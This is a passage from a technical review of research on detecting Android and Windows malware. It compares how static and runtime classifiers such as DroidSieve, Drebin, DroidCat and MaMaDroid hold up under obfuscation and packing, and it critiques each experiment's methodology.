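*DroidSieve* (Suarez-Tangil, Dash and colleagues, 2017) kept many of the features that Garcia and colleagues had rejected and added others based on traces that obfuscation or repackaging might leave. Criminals often make malware by adding code to a legitimate app. The added components may have names that don't match the rest of the package, and a program may be hidden among the app's resources with an image file extension. DroidSieve checks for such inconsistencies and records whether an app uses reflection, encryption or dynamic code loading, along with its permissions, API calls and events. An Extra Trees classifier, which combines the votes of many randomised decision trees, uses these features to classify the app.

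To find out which features survive obfuscation, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues compared 1,260 malicious apps from the MalGenome collection with obfuscated versions made by Maiorca and colleagues. The table shows how many apps had each property. It also includes 8,041 benign apps vetted by McAfee, an antivirus company.

| Property | Benign apps | Malware, original | Malware, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
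| Calls Android's text-message functions | 5.6% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Calls the function that reads the SIM card's serial number | 9.2% | 50.6% | 0.1% |
| Requests permission to read contacts | 22.9% | 36.3% | 38.8% |
| Has a background service with a mismatched name | 43.4% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Uses reflection | 74.1% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

After obfuscation, the two API features disappeared, while the permission and the mismatched names stayed about as common as before. Reflection was slightly less common in the original malware than in benign apps, but nearly every obfuscated malicious app used it.

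DroidSieve caught 92.38% of the obfuscated malware (1,164 of 1,260 apps) after training on the original versions, and 96.11% of the originals after training on the obfuscated versions. When trained on two thirds of the obfuscated malware and tested on the rest, it caught 99.02% and flagged no benign apps. Extracting the features took a median of 2.5 seconds per app. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues also trained a classifier with Drebin's features on the same original malware, and it caught none of the obfuscated apps. With Drebin's larger malware collection as training data, it caught 11%, against 100% for DroidSieve.

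The training set contained the original of every app in the test, so the 92.38% is a fair measure of how well DroidSieve recognises known malware after obfuscation, but a weak measure of how well it would detect new obfuscated malware.

The 99.02% figure has a different problem, which comes from how Android apps are signed. Every app carries a digital signature with a dated certificate, and one of DroidSieve's features records whether the developer created the certificate within a day of signing the app. This feature's importance score was 0.012 for the original malware and 0.181 for the obfuscated malware, where it ranked first and the next feature scored 0.067. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues interpret it as a sign that malware developers use automated repackaging tools. But anyone who alters an app has to sign it again, and researchers had altered all 1,260 of the obfuscated apps, so the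 feature may partly identify apps that went through their laboratory. Since nobody had obfuscated the benign apps for the test, a classifier could also do well by learning to recognise the obfuscator.

### Spreading the weight over many features

Demontis and colleagues left Drebin's features alone and changed how the classifier learns from them. Drebin's training looks for the weights w that minimise

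½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The first sum, over the features, keeps the weights small. The second, over the training apps, penalises each app that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. yᵢ is +1 for a malicious app and −1 for a benign one, f(xᵢ) is the app's score, and C sets the balance between the two sums. Demontis and colleagues minimise the same expression but keep every weight between a lower and an upper limit.

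The limits matter because each feature is either 0 or 1, so changing one feature moves the score by exactly that feature's weight. If an attacker changes m features, the score can fall by at most m times the largest weight. In the toy classifier, hiding the SMS-sending call was enough to lower the fake game's score from 2.5 to below the threshold of 2.0. If ten strings contributed 0.25 each instead, hiding one would lower the score only to 2.25, and an attacker would have to hide at least two before the classifier missed the game.

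With real data, the largest weight was about 2.5 in ordinary Drebin and 0.5 in the version with limited weights. Demontis and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the classifier completely. Changing two features lowered Drebin's detection rate to 60%, while lowering the new version's rate that far took changes to fifteen. The new version detected slightly less unaltered malware. It also has to rely on many features at once, which Demontis and colleagues describe as a trade-off between security and sparsity. That presumably also makes its verdicts harder to explain by pointing to a few strings.

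Demontis and colleagues tested the classifiers on about 1,500 malware samples that Maiorca and colleagues had processed with a commercial obfuscator. Four single techniques and three combinations of them produced about 10,500 altered apps. Demontis and colleagues trained the classifiers on 30,000 apps from the Drebin collection and set each one to flag 1% of benign apps. Every classifier detected at least 90% of the malware under every treatment. Renaming, string encryption and reflection had little effect. Encrypting the app's classes removed more of the code's features, but the manifest stayed mostly intact and the classifiers could still use it. Ordinary Drebin usually did somewhat worse than the version with limited weights, though the gap was much smaller than in the simulated attack. The Drebin collection also contained the originals of some samples, which would make detection easier.

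### Why Drebin scored 0% in two tests and over 90% in another

Garcia and colleagues could not obtain the original Drebin program, so they used their own version with only three of its eight feature sets. They chose the sets they considered most distinctive: network addresses, requested permissions, and the permissions the app uses. Most of the resulting features were network addresses, and their obfuscator encrypted the strings that contained them. This explains much of the 0%, which is therefore weak evidence about the complete Drebin.

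The contrast with DroidSieve's test is harder to explain. Both teams used obfuscated malware from Maiorca and colleagues, and both sets drew on MalGenome, so the samples alone can't account for a gap between 11% and 90%. But the training differed. Demontis and colleagues used a linear classifier, a much larger set of benign apps, and a threshold chosen to give 1% false alarms. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues used decision trees, and reported that their Drebin classifier's most important features included web addresses and similar strings, which obfuscators easily remove.

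In both tests, obfuscation left the permissions in the manifest unchanged, so a classifier that relied on them could still detect the apps, while one that relied on web addresses could not. If this explanation is right, Drebin's features withstand obfuscation better than the two scores of 0% suggest, and the choice of training data and algorithm can determine whether a detector still works. It would also support limiting weights, even though this helped only a little in the commercial obfuscation test. Independent teams later tested Drebin and RevealDroid under conditions that neither detector's designers had chosen.

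### Obfuscation in 114,560 apps

Researchers did most of the obfuscating in all of these experiments. Dong and colleagues instead studied how app developers and malware authors obfuscate their code. They checked for four techniques in 26,614 apps from Google Play, 65,666 from six Chinese app markets and 22,280 malware samples, all collected in 2016 and 2017.

*Renaming* was most common in the Chinese markets, which Dong and colleagues attribute to heavy piracy there. The 63.5% figure for malware covers only renaming. They found that some of the malware without renaming seemed to be written by beginners, and some was actually harmless apps that scanners had flagged because of an advertising library. To detect renaming, they trained a classifier on the letter patterns in names, and it mislabelled 6 of 1,000 obfuscated apps and none of 1,000 ordinary ones.

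*String encryption* distinguished malware from benign apps much more clearly, since almost no benign apps used it and malware used it far more often. Dong and colleagues suggest that ordinary developers were content with renaming, and that the tools offering string encryption were expensive or hard to configure.

Reflection was about equally common in benign apps and malware, but static tools could identify fewer of the functions that malware called this way. Dong and colleagues traced the target names back through the code and recovered 65.7% of the targets in Google Play apps, 50.2% in apps from the Chinese markets and 27.1% in malware. Most of the names they couldn't recover in malware were produced by decryption functions. The second most frequent target they recovered in malware, with 2,142 calls, was the function that gives an app access to Android's text-message service.

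Packing was more common in malware and in the Chinese markets than on Google Play, partly because several Chinese companies offered it as a free online service.

### Do altered features still carry information?

Garcia and colleagues dropped features that obfuscation can alter, reasoning that a classifier shouldn't depend on something an opponent can change. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues kept them, reasoning that a wide mixture of features works for both plain and obfuscated malware and that the alteration is itself a clue. Garcia and colleagues' detector, RevealDroid, also uses traces of obfuscation, because it counts unresolved reflective calls. When they used an algorithm to pick the 1,054 most useful features from more than a million, it kept five summary counts of reflective calls.

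Whether component names remain useful after obfuscation depends largely on how a detector records them. Garcia and colleagues were right that exact names are useless after renaming, but their argument doesn't apply to DroidSieve's check of whether a component's name fits its package. The share of malware with mismatched services hardly changed under obfuscation (72.6% and 74.3%).

Researchers still disagree about whether to use events as features. RevealDroid leaves them out because apps can encrypt the strings that name them. In DroidSieve's rankings, two event features (changes in signal strength and in the battery) were among the top three for both original and obfuscated malware. Each team's data support its own choice because the obfuscators differed. Garcia and colleagues used custom encryption that hid the event names. DroidSieve's obfuscated samples, from Maiorca and colleagues, were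 made with an obfuscator that mostly left the manifest alone, where apps declare many of their events. DroidSieve's results therefore justify keeping event features against that obfuscator, but they don't show what would happen if malware authors also hid the events.

The measurements of reflection by Dong and colleagues favour RevealDroid's finer categories. Knowing that an app uses reflection barely helps a classifier detect malware, but knowing that a reflective call has an unreadable target helps somewhat. If 10% of reflective calls come from malware, the recovery rates above imply that a call whose target the tool cannot read has about a 19% chance of coming from malware when the other apps resemble those on Google Play, and about 14% when they resemble those in the Chinese markets. An unreadable target is therefore useful alongside other evidence but far too weak to justify flagging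 an app by itself.

The value of such evidence also depends on how ordinary developers write apps, which changes over time. In DroidSieve's data, 0.4% of the benign apps in a collection from 2012 and 2013 loaded code dynamically, compared with 32% of the benign apps in the McAfee collection, which runs to 2016. The figure for malware was about 3.5%. A classifier trained with the older benign apps would learn that dynamic loading suggests malware, and one trained with the newer apps would learn the opposite. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues accept this and leave it to analysts to remove outdated features when they retrain. RevealDroid's count of unresolved calls would likewise lose much of its value if ordinary developers began to encrypt their strings as often as malware authors do.

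## 2018 to 2019: runtime features are compared with static ones

RevealDroid and DroidSieve rely on properties of an app's files that obfuscation tends to leave unchanged. Runtime detectors rely on the app's behavior, such as sending text messages, which obfuscation must preserve for the malware to serve its purpose. In 2018 and 2019, several teams tested how much runtime features help on Android, and their results varied with how they trained the classifiers.

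### The argument from unchanged behaviour

Call the original program P, its obfuscated version P′, and the inputs it receives during a run x. The inputs include taps on the screen, incoming messages and replies from servers. A run produces a trace t(P, x), the record of what the program did. If obfuscation preserves behaviour, then

t(P′, x) ≈ t(P, x),

and a classifier that takes all its features from the trace should give both versions the same verdict. A static classifier has no such protection, because its features come from files that the obfuscator rewrites.

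If the fake game hides its call to sendTextMessage() behind reflection and an encrypted name, it still has to decrypt the name before it can send a message. Android then runs the same function as before. A monitor that logs framework calls records sendTextMessage(), and one that logs system calls records the same low-level requests as it did before the call was hidden.

Moses and Mordekhay (2018), in *Android app deobfuscation using static-dynamic cooperation*, used this fact to help a static tool. Their system, built at the security company Check Point, finds where an app calls its own decryption function, runs those calls in an emulator, and puts the decrypted strings back into the code. They tested it on 586 apps whose strings one commercial obfuscator had encrypted. In 61 of them, the static tool then found data flows it had missed before, some involving text messages or Google account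 credentials.

The two traces match only approximately. Obfuscation guarantees only that the user sees the same behaviour, and a monitor may record more than that. The obfuscated game does extra work, such as decrypting strings and passing through added functions. Little of this work appears in a system-call log because it happens inside the app, but a log of every function call gains an entry each time an added function runs. Even an unaltered app produces somewhat different traces between runs.

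Moser, Kruegel and Kirda made this argument for Windows and Linux programs before Android malware existed, in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007). They first showed that obfuscation could defeat both virus scanners and a more advanced static detector. They reasoned that no static tool can work out everything a program will do, whereas running the program under a monitor reveals the instructions it executes. They called dynamic analysis "a necessary complement" to static analysis and claimed that it resists many kinds of obfuscation, though not all. They tested only static detectors, so they had no measurements to support the claim about dynamic ones.

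The argument also depends on three conditions:

- *The behaviour must occur during the run.* Moses and Mordekhay point out that malware may wait for a user's input, a network event or a later date. The Vienna team behind the 2007 argument devoted another paper that year, *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, to the problem that one run follows only one path through a program.
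- *The monitor must record the behaviour.* A tool that traces only the code present at installation misses code that the app loads later.
- *The program must act normally while someone is watching it.* Malware that recognises an emulator can behave like a harmless app.

When one of these conditions fails, the traces may still match. If the fake game does nothing suspicious in an emulator, it leaves the same harmless trace before and after obfuscation, and the classifier labels both versions benign. The experiments of 2018 and 2019 mostly examined whether obfuscation disturbs the trace, which is a separate question from how often real malware meets the conditions.

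### Opcode sequences against system calls

In 2018, Bacci, Bartoli and colleagues tested a static and a runtime classifier on the same apps before and after obfuscation (*Impact of Code Obfuscation on Android Malware Detection*). They used 3,500 benign apps from Google Play and 3,500 malicious ones from the Drebin collection.

The static classifier counts how often each run of three consecutive opcodes occurs in an app. To choose its features, it scores each run o by

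d(o) = |f_M(o) − f_B(o)| / max(f_M(o), f_B(o)),

where f_M(o) and f_B(o) are the run's average frequencies in the malicious and benign training apps. A run with a frequency of 0.4% in malware and 0.1% in benign apps scores 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Bacci and colleagues discarded runs that occurred in only one of the two groups, because a classifier that relied on them might not work on new apps. They kept up to 2,000 of the highest-scoring runs.

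The runtime classifier does much the same with sequences of three consecutive system calls, and keeps 750 of them. Bacci and colleagues recorded the traces by running each app ten times on a real phone, for at most a minute per run, while a tool simulated random use of the screen. Both classifiers are support vector machines with a curved boundary instead of Drebin's flat one.

They then applied eight changes together to every malicious app. Three alter the package by rebuilding it, signing it with a new key and renaming it. The other five rename classes, encode strings, add an intermediate function to every call, reorder instructions and insert instructions that have no effect. They left the benign apps unchanged.

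The test used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the apps into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served as the test set. The table gives the average error rates, first for classifiers trained only on unaltered malware and then for classifiers also trained on obfuscated malware.

| Malware in the training data | Detector | Benign apps flagged | Original malware missed | Obfuscated malware missed |
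|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | Static | 3.7% | 2.6% | 89.8% |
| Original only | Runtime | 9.9% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Original and obfuscated | Static | 6.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Original and obfuscated | Runtime | 10.7% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

When trained only on unaltered malware, the static detector missed about nine in ten of the obfuscated apps. The runtime detector's miss rate rose by 1.7 percentage points, not much more than the standard deviation of 1.4 points across its ten rounds on the original malware.

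Both results follow from how the obfuscation works. Inserting an instruction into a run of three opcodes breaks up the run. Bacci and colleagues identify call indirection, reordering and added instructions as the changes that affected opcode runs most. These changes happen inside the app and add no system calls, so the sequence of system calls stays much the same.

The runtime detector did worse than the static one on unobfuscated apps, which Bacci and colleagues attribute to variation between runs. If 10% of apps are malicious, as Liu and colleagues estimate, the runtime detector would catch 94 of the 100 malicious apps in a set of 1,000 unobfuscated ones and wrongly flag 89 benign apps. The static detector would catch 97 and wrongly flag 33.

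The 89.8% is also weak evidence about static analysis in general, because the eight changes damage opcode runs the most. None of them removes an API call from the code or an ordinary permission from the manifest, so a detector that used those features would probably have lost much less. The experiment supports the argument about changes inside an app's code, but it doesn't test the claim about reflective calls, because none of the eight changes used reflection.

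The runtime detector may also have benefited from having the same apps in training and testing. Bacci and colleagues split each app's ten traces at random between the two sets, so the detector could be tested on an app it had trained on. By their description, the obfuscated test apps also included altered copies of malware in the training data. The miss rates of 5.8% and 7.5% therefore probably understate how often the detector would miss malware it had never seen. The small gap between them is better evidence, because it shows that an altered app's trace still resembles the original's.

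### Training on obfuscated malware

In the last two rows of the table, half of the malware in the training data was obfuscated. With this training data, the static detector missed only 0.1% of the obfuscated malware and did better than the runtime detector on all three measures. Bacci and colleagues concluded that opcode runs can identify malware despite obfuscation, as long as the training data include obfuscated examples.

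The 0.1% miss rate is suspiciously low, however, since the static detector missed 0.6% of the original malware. This is probably because Bacci and colleagues used one tool to make all the obfuscated apps, for both training and testing, and applied it only to malware. Any opcode pattern that the tool left behind was a sure sign of malware in this experiment, as the new signing certificates may have been in DroidSieve's. The pattern would be less reliable in practice, since developers of harmless apps use similar tools. The experiment had no obfuscated benign apps, so the 6.6% false-alarm rate doesn't include the errors that such apps might cause.

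A fairer test of retraining would obfuscate both groups and hold back one technique or tool for the final test. Bacci and colleagues left testing on techniques without training examples to future work. Until a company has collected examples of a new technique, its static classifier is in the same position as the one that missed 89.8%. The runtime detector missed 7.5% without having seen any obfuscated malware, the strongest result for runtime features in the experiment. The value of this advantage depends on how quickly defenders can collect or produce examples of new techniques, and on whether they accept more false alarms in the meantime.

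### The same model on code and on traces

Bacci and colleagues' two detectors differ in their features as well as their data sources, since one uses opcodes and the other system calls. In *A Family of Droids*, Onwuzurike, Almeida and colleagues (2018) removed the difference in features by using API calls for both sources. They applied MaMaDroid's method, which turns sequences of API calls into probabilities, to call graphs extracted from the code and to the calls recorded while apps ran. They added no obfuscation, so the test compares the two sources on apps as they circulate.

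The researchers collected 2,723 benign apps and 2,694 malicious ones, with nearly all of the malware labelled in 2017. To produce the traces, they ran the apps on virtual phones in two ways. A program called Monkey sent random taps and other events to each app for five minutes, and about 5,000 paid volunteers each used four of the apps through a web browser.

In MaMaDroid's package mode, the static version had an F1 of 0.91. The runtime version had 0.92 with Monkey and 0.88 with the volunteers, who triggered less of the apps' code. Merging the static and runtime sequences gave 0.92 with Monkey and 0.90 with the volunteers. In family mode, every score was between 0.85 and 0.88. So when the model is the same and nobody has added obfuscation, using static code or runtime traces makes little difference to F1.

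The F1 scores cover only the apps that each method could process. Static extraction produced call graphs for 2,443 of the 2,694 malicious apps, and Monkey produced traces for 1,892. Many of the remaining apps had no screen to interact with, failed to install or yielded no trace. Both versions caught 93% of the malware they processed. If unprocessed malware counted as missed, the static version would have caught about 84% of all the malware and the runtime version about 65%. An app store would need some other check for the unprocessed apps and should be wary of any with no visible screen.

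### FeatureAnalytics and thirty system calls

Deepa, Radhamani and colleagues (2018), in *FeatureAnalytics*, reported a much larger advantage for runtime features. They collected 2,000 benign apps from Google Play and other markets, and 1,500 malicious apps, including 496 ransomware samples. They ran each app in an emulator, sent it 2,500 random events along with simulated calls, text messages and location changes, and logged its system calls.

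Their main contribution is a method for choosing which system calls to keep. It first looks for calls whose values determine whether an app is malicious or benign. In their example with seven apps, grouping the apps by one call's values puts five of them in groups that are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so the call scores 5/7, or 0.71. Adding a second call raises the count to all seven, so the method keeps both. A statistical test then removes calls whose average values differ too little between malware and benign apps, which cut the list by about half.

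The detector reached 99.9% accuracy with 30 system calls and a random forest. Deepa and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.95 for permissions, up to 0.98 for opcodes and about 0.91 for API calls on the same apps. They concluded that system calls represent malicious behaviour better than static features do.

The abstract gives a false positive rate of 1%, but the tables give 0.001, or 0.1%. Only the lower figure fits the reported accuracy, because wrongly flagging 1% of the benign apps would alone reduce accuracy to about 99.4%. The accuracies in the tables differ by multiples of about 0.094 percentage points, or one app in 1,067, so the tests probably covered about that many apps, fewer than a third of the collection. At that size, the best result corresponds to one misclassified app, and differences of a few tenths of a point between settings amount to two or three apps.

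The advantage of system calls also depended on the selection method and the learning algorithm. When Deepa and colleagues chose system calls with standard selection methods, accuracy was mostly between 89% and 92%. Even with their own selection method, AdaBoost, another learning algorithm, averaged about 90% at best. Those results are no better than the ones for static features. The ransomware may also have contributed to the advantage, since a program that encrypts many files makes an unusual number of file requests. That would be a real difference in behaviour, but it would be weak evidence that system calls help detect malware that behaves more quietly.

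Deepa and colleagues state in *FeatureAnalytics* that obfuscation does not affect classifiers based on system calls, but they did not test this by obfuscating any apps. They also write that renaming classes and methods can defeat opcode features, though renaming alone does not change the opcodes. Their timing data are more useful. Recording system calls took about three minutes per app, while extracting opcodes and API calls took about one second.

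### DroidCat's case against system calls

Deepa and colleagues argued that a system-call detector would be hard to fool, because malware authors would have to add activity until the app's system calls looked like those of a benign app, and the extra activity would show up in the phone's processor and battery use. Cai, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *DroidCat*, disagreed. They cited earlier research in which programs achieved the same result through different system calls, and concluded that a detector should not rely on system calls. They also argued against monitoring only a list of sensitive API functions, since harmless apps use those too and some malware does its damage by sending messages to other apps.

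Bacci and colleagues used changes that target the code and so leave system calls alone. Cai and colleagues worry instead about a malware author who knows that the detector reads system calls and deliberately changes them. Such changes also preserve what the user sees, so the argument that obfuscation leaves behaviour unchanged does not show that a detector can withstand them.

DroidCat therefore records every function call an app makes, whether to the app's own code, to libraries or to Android, and every message between app components. It adds recording instructions to the app's code before running it. The log includes calls made by reflection, so an encrypted function name does not hide the function that runs.

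Cai and colleagues began with 122 possible features and measured them on 136 benign and 135 malicious apps. They kept the 70 whose averages differed by at least two percentage points between the groups. Most of them are proportions:

| Feature (average share) | Benign apps | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls that go to Android's framework | 91% | 80% |
| Function calls from one framework function to another | 60% | 8% |
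| Component messages that name a specific recipient in another app | 10% | 42% |
| Data-carrying messages that contain an address such as a web link | 10% | 30% |

The features describing how calls are distributed among the app, its libraries and Android contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. The message features contributed least, although messages were part of the reason for the design.

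For the main tests, Cai and colleagues used 34,343 apps from 2009 to 2017, divided into four periods. Within each period they trained on the oldest 70% of each class and tested on the newest 30%, so that no training app was newer than the apps being classified. DroidCat's F1 averaged 97.4%, with little variation between periods. On the two most recent periods, they compared it with the static detector DroidSieve and an earlier runtime detector by Afonso and colleagues that counts system calls and API calls from fixed lists. DroidCat's F1 was 11 points higher than the better of the two on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 15 points higher on apps from 2014 and 2015.

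### DroidCat and obfuscated malware

Cai and colleagues tested the detectors against obfuscation using malware from PRAGuard, the collection that Maiorca and colleagues had obfuscated. They combined its most heavily altered part with three sets of benign apps. DroidCat's F1 averaged 96.6%, while the other two detectors each averaged 79.6%.

This is weaker evidence for runtime features than it looks, because the detector by Afonso and colleagues also uses runtime features, and its average was almost the same as that of the static DroidSieve. DroidSieve also did about as well on the obfuscated apps as on apps without added obfuscation, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. DroidCat was already ahead of DroidSieve before the obfuscation, so most of its lead must come from something other than the obfuscation, such as the choice of features or how well each detector suits these apps.

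The F1 of Afonso and colleagues' detector fell by more than 30 points when it had to sort the obfuscated malware into families. Cai and colleagues attribute this to obfuscation, although the malware also came from a different collection than in their earlier tests. If they are right, obfuscation can substantially change counts taken from a running app, despite the argument that runtime features should hold up because the app's behaviour stays the same.

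Both the training and test sets contained obfuscated malware, so the experiment resembles Bacci and colleagues' retraining test more than their first one. It doesn't show how DroidCat would do on a technique absent from its training data. Some of the benign apps were obfuscated too, which makes this a better test than one in which only the malware is obfuscated. But PRAGuard's samples go back to 2013 or earlier, according to the description of *AndroOBFS*, a newer collection of obfuscated malware, while one of the benign sets dated from 2016 and 2017. A classifier could partly separate these groups by recognising how apps of different years are built.

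The toy call graph of the fake game suggests why training matters particularly for DroidCat. If each call runs once, call indirection halves the framework's share of logged calls, as it does in the graph. Reflection raises the share from 0.75 to about 0.86, because it adds three lookup calls and the SMS-sending call still appears. Either change would barely affect a system-call log. DroidCat's features are therefore less stable than the original argument for runtime features suggests, but also less exposed to deliberate changes in system calls.

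The shift could also produce false alarms. In the averages above, about 40 of every 100 calls in a benign app do not run from one framework function to another. If obfuscation added an intermediate function to each of those 40, there would be 140 calls, 91 of them to the framework. The framework's share would fall from 91% to 65%, well below the 80% typical of malware. DroidCat uses 70 features, and training on obfuscated benign apps could reduce its reliance on this one, but a classifier trained without such apps might flag them.

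Cai and colleagues also checked whether DroidCat needs runs that reach most of an app. Its scores improved by at most 1.5 points on apps where random input had reached at least half of the developer's code. That suggests the proportions settle fairly early in a run, although a malicious function that never runs cannot affect them.

DroidCat does not trace native code or code that an app loads while running. Cai and colleagues tested it only on an emulator, and they took its high scores as a sign that malware that recognises emulators is not a problem for it. The scores are weak evidence for that, because the tests included no malware chosen for this ability. The team also left out apps that it could not trace. In the obfuscation test, it kept 1,214 of 1,362 malicious apps after dropping those for which it could not compute every detector's features.

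DroidCat needed about 354 seconds per app, mostly because it runs each app for five minutes, while DroidSieve needed about 78. Cai and colleagues suggest that an app store could run DroidCat on apps in batches. With 100 emulators running continuously, checking the 4.2 million apps on Google Play once would take about 172 days, compared with 38 days for DroidSieve on 100 machines.

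## 2020 to 2024: published detectors are tested side by side

In most earlier experiments, a detector's designers also chose the apps, the obfuscation and the competing systems. Starting in 2020, single teams ran many classifiers on the same programs. The first of these comparisons dealt with packing on Windows, and three later ones tested published Android detectors, including Drebin and MaMaDroid.

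### Packed Windows programs

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores it in memory when it runs. A static tool finds the routine and a block of scrambled data where the code used to be. Some static classifiers had scored well on collections full of packed malware, although many researchers assumed that packing would defeat them. A common explanation was that these classifiers had only learned to recognise packing, which occurs more often in malware. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) tested that explanation.

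The study used 50,724 Windows programs that were in circulation in 2017: 33,681 malicious and packed, 12,647 benign and packed, and 4,396 benign and unpacked. The researchers identified packed programs mainly by running them and watching for code that writes instructions to memory and then executes them. They then packed every program again with nine commercial or free packers and one of their own. Some packers failed on some programs, but this produced 341,444 packed files whose packer was known for certain. The researchers extracted 56,543 static features from each file, such as header fields, imported functions, strings and short runs of bytes. The published results are for a random forest, and other algorithms behaved similarly.

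The first experiment imitated careless data collection by training the classifier on packed malware and only unpacked benign programs. Among benign programs it had not seen, the classifier wrongly flagged 2.6% of the unpacked ones and 23.4% of the packed ones.

Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier to name the packer used on a program, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. They then trained a malware classifier on benign programs packed with four of the packers and malicious programs packed with the other five, and tested it with the two groups of packers swapped. They repeated this for every possible division of the packers, and accuracy never rose above 12.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier had learned almost nothing except which packers went with which label. Earlier Android experiments that obfuscated only the malware may have had the same flaw.

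To remove the shortcut, the team gave benign and malicious programs the same mixture of packers. When the training data contained no packed benign programs, the classifier flagged 99.8% of the packed benign test programs as malware. When all the benign training programs were packed, it flagged 16.0%. When training and testing used the same single packer, it missed 3% to 9% of the malware and flagged 4% to 10% of the benign programs, depending on the packer. These results also contradicted the assumption that packing defeats static classifiers, at least for packers that the classifier had trained on.

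### What packers leave behind

The classifier could still tell the two groups apart because packers leave parts of the file readable. Windows programs often contain other files, and most packers keep those files' headers even when they scramble the contents. The header of one type of compressed archive appeared in 6,717 of the benign programs in the original collection and only 1,269 of the malicious ones. A program containing such an archive was therefore probably benign, although the archive doesn't show what the program does.

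The size of a program's initialised data was another useful feature, but malicious programs had more of it than benign ones when packed with five of the nine packers and less when packed with three others. A classifier trained on programs from one packer could therefore learn a rule that was reversed for another.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested this by leaving one packer at a time out of the training data. The F1 on the omitted packer was at least 0.90 for six of the nine packers. For the other three, the classifier flagged 44%, 47% and 83% of the benign programs but missed hardly any malware. When the team trained on all nine packers and tested on the packed programs from the original collection, the classifier instead missed about 42% of the malware and flagged 7% of the benign programs. This second test is closer to what an antivirus company faces, because malware authors often write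 their own packers.

The team's own packer encrypts the whole program, leaving none of the original readable. Even when trained and tested only on programs packed this way, the classifier reached just 73% accuracy, mostly by using file size and the randomness of the file's contents. When the team removed those two features and selected the others again, accuracy fell to 50%. A static classifier has no sound basis for telling malicious programs from benign ones packed this way, however much training data it has.

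### Commercial engines and the labels they supply

Aghakhani and colleagues also submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious programs from each packer to VirusTotal, where they looked at six engines whose makers describe them as static machine-learning detectors. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign programs and missed between 9% and 34% of the malicious ones. For every packer, each engine flagged benign and malicious programs at rates within two percentage points of each other, so its verdict on a packed file gave almost no information about whether the file was malicious.

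The same bias affects research data labelled with VirusTotal. When the team packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with one commercial packer, 564 of them got more than ten detections. Labelling files by their number of detections would class those programs as malware, and a classifier trained on the labels would learn to treat packing as a sign of malware. The Android studies below also take their labels from VirusTotal, so they may have a milder version of the problem, although nobody in these studies measured it.

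Aghakhani and colleagues concluded that detectors should combine static and runtime features. They did not test a runtime classifier, so this is their judgement rather than an experimental result. Their data preparation also shows how runtime analysis can fail. Their tools, two of which ran the programs, found no sign of packing in 5,752 malicious files. The researchers examined 20 of these by hand and found that 18 contained unpacking code and had used techniques to avoid detection. They discarded all 5,752 files.

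### Eight Android detectors

The first of the Android comparisons is *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, which Molina-Coronado and colleagues posted in 2022 and published in 2023. They tried to rebuild ten detectors but had to drop two, one because its published description left out too many details and the other because their version scored far below the reported results.

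They trained the remaining eight on 3,360 malicious and 3,360 benign apps from 2012 to 2015. For the obfuscation tests, they took a random tenth of the apps from those years, both malicious and benign, and altered them in three ways: renaming, changes to the structure of the code (including call indirection and reflection), and encryption of strings and of some other files in the package. A final version of each app combined all three. The table compares that version with the ordinary test.

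| Detector | Main features | Malware caught, ordinary test | Benign apps flagged, ordinary test | Malware caught, all changes | Benign apps flagged, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Permissions, API calls, other strings | 95.3% | 4.3% | 79.6% | 13.6% |
| DroidDet | Permissions, events, API calls | 93.6% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 2.9% |
| MaMaDroid | Call-graph probabilities | 93.0% | 8.5% | 53.3% | 4.8% |
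| AndroDialysis | Permissions, events | 84.8% | 29.1% | 45.9% | 8.6% |
| HMMDetector | Opcode sequences | 82.4% | 56.0% | 91.1% | 77.9% |
| BasicBlocks | Blocks of instructions | 82.3% | 9.7% | 17.2% | 9.5% |
| ICCDetector | Messages between components | 80.0% | 9.3% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| DroidDetector | Permissions, API calls | 47.2% | 33.5% | 15.7% | 21.1% |

The false-alarm rates matter as much as the detection rates. HMMDetector caught more malware after obfuscation, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Drebin kept the best detection rate of the usable detectors, but its false alarms tripled. MaMaDroid missed almost half of the malware and raised fewer false alarms than before. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 apps were malicious, Drebin would catch 95 of them and raise 39 false alarms before obfuscation, then catch 80 and raise 122 false alarms afterwards. MaMaDroid would catch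 93 and raise 77 false alarms before, then catch 53 and raise 43 afterwards. About 71% of Drebin's alarms would be correct before obfuscation and 39% afterwards, while MaMaDroid's share would stay at about 55%.

When the changes were tested separately, Drebin was almost unaffected by renaming (95.0% caught) and structural changes (96.8%), but caught only 73.8% after encryption, which hides the web addresses and other strings it relies on. DroidDet caught 93.4% after encryption but only 56.0% after the structural changes. The cause of DroidDet's loss is uncertain. Reflection is the likely suspect because it hides API calls, while call indirection leaves the list of them intact. But hidden API calls can't explain why AndroDialysis dropped from 84.8% to 37.6% under the same structural changes. It relies on permissions and events instead of API calls, and an app declares its permissions, and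 usually its events, in the manifest.

The results probably understate the effect of obfuscation on the detection of malware that a detector has never seen. Molina-Coronado and colleagues drew the obfuscated apps from the whole 2012 to 2015 collection, 70% of which was training data, so a detector had probably trained on the original versions of about 70% of them. This would explain why Drebin wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the renamed benign apps, against 4.3% in the ordinary test. Many of the malicious apps were also near-copies of one another. Removing apps with identical counts of API calls reduced the number of malicious apps from 4,800 to 2,588.

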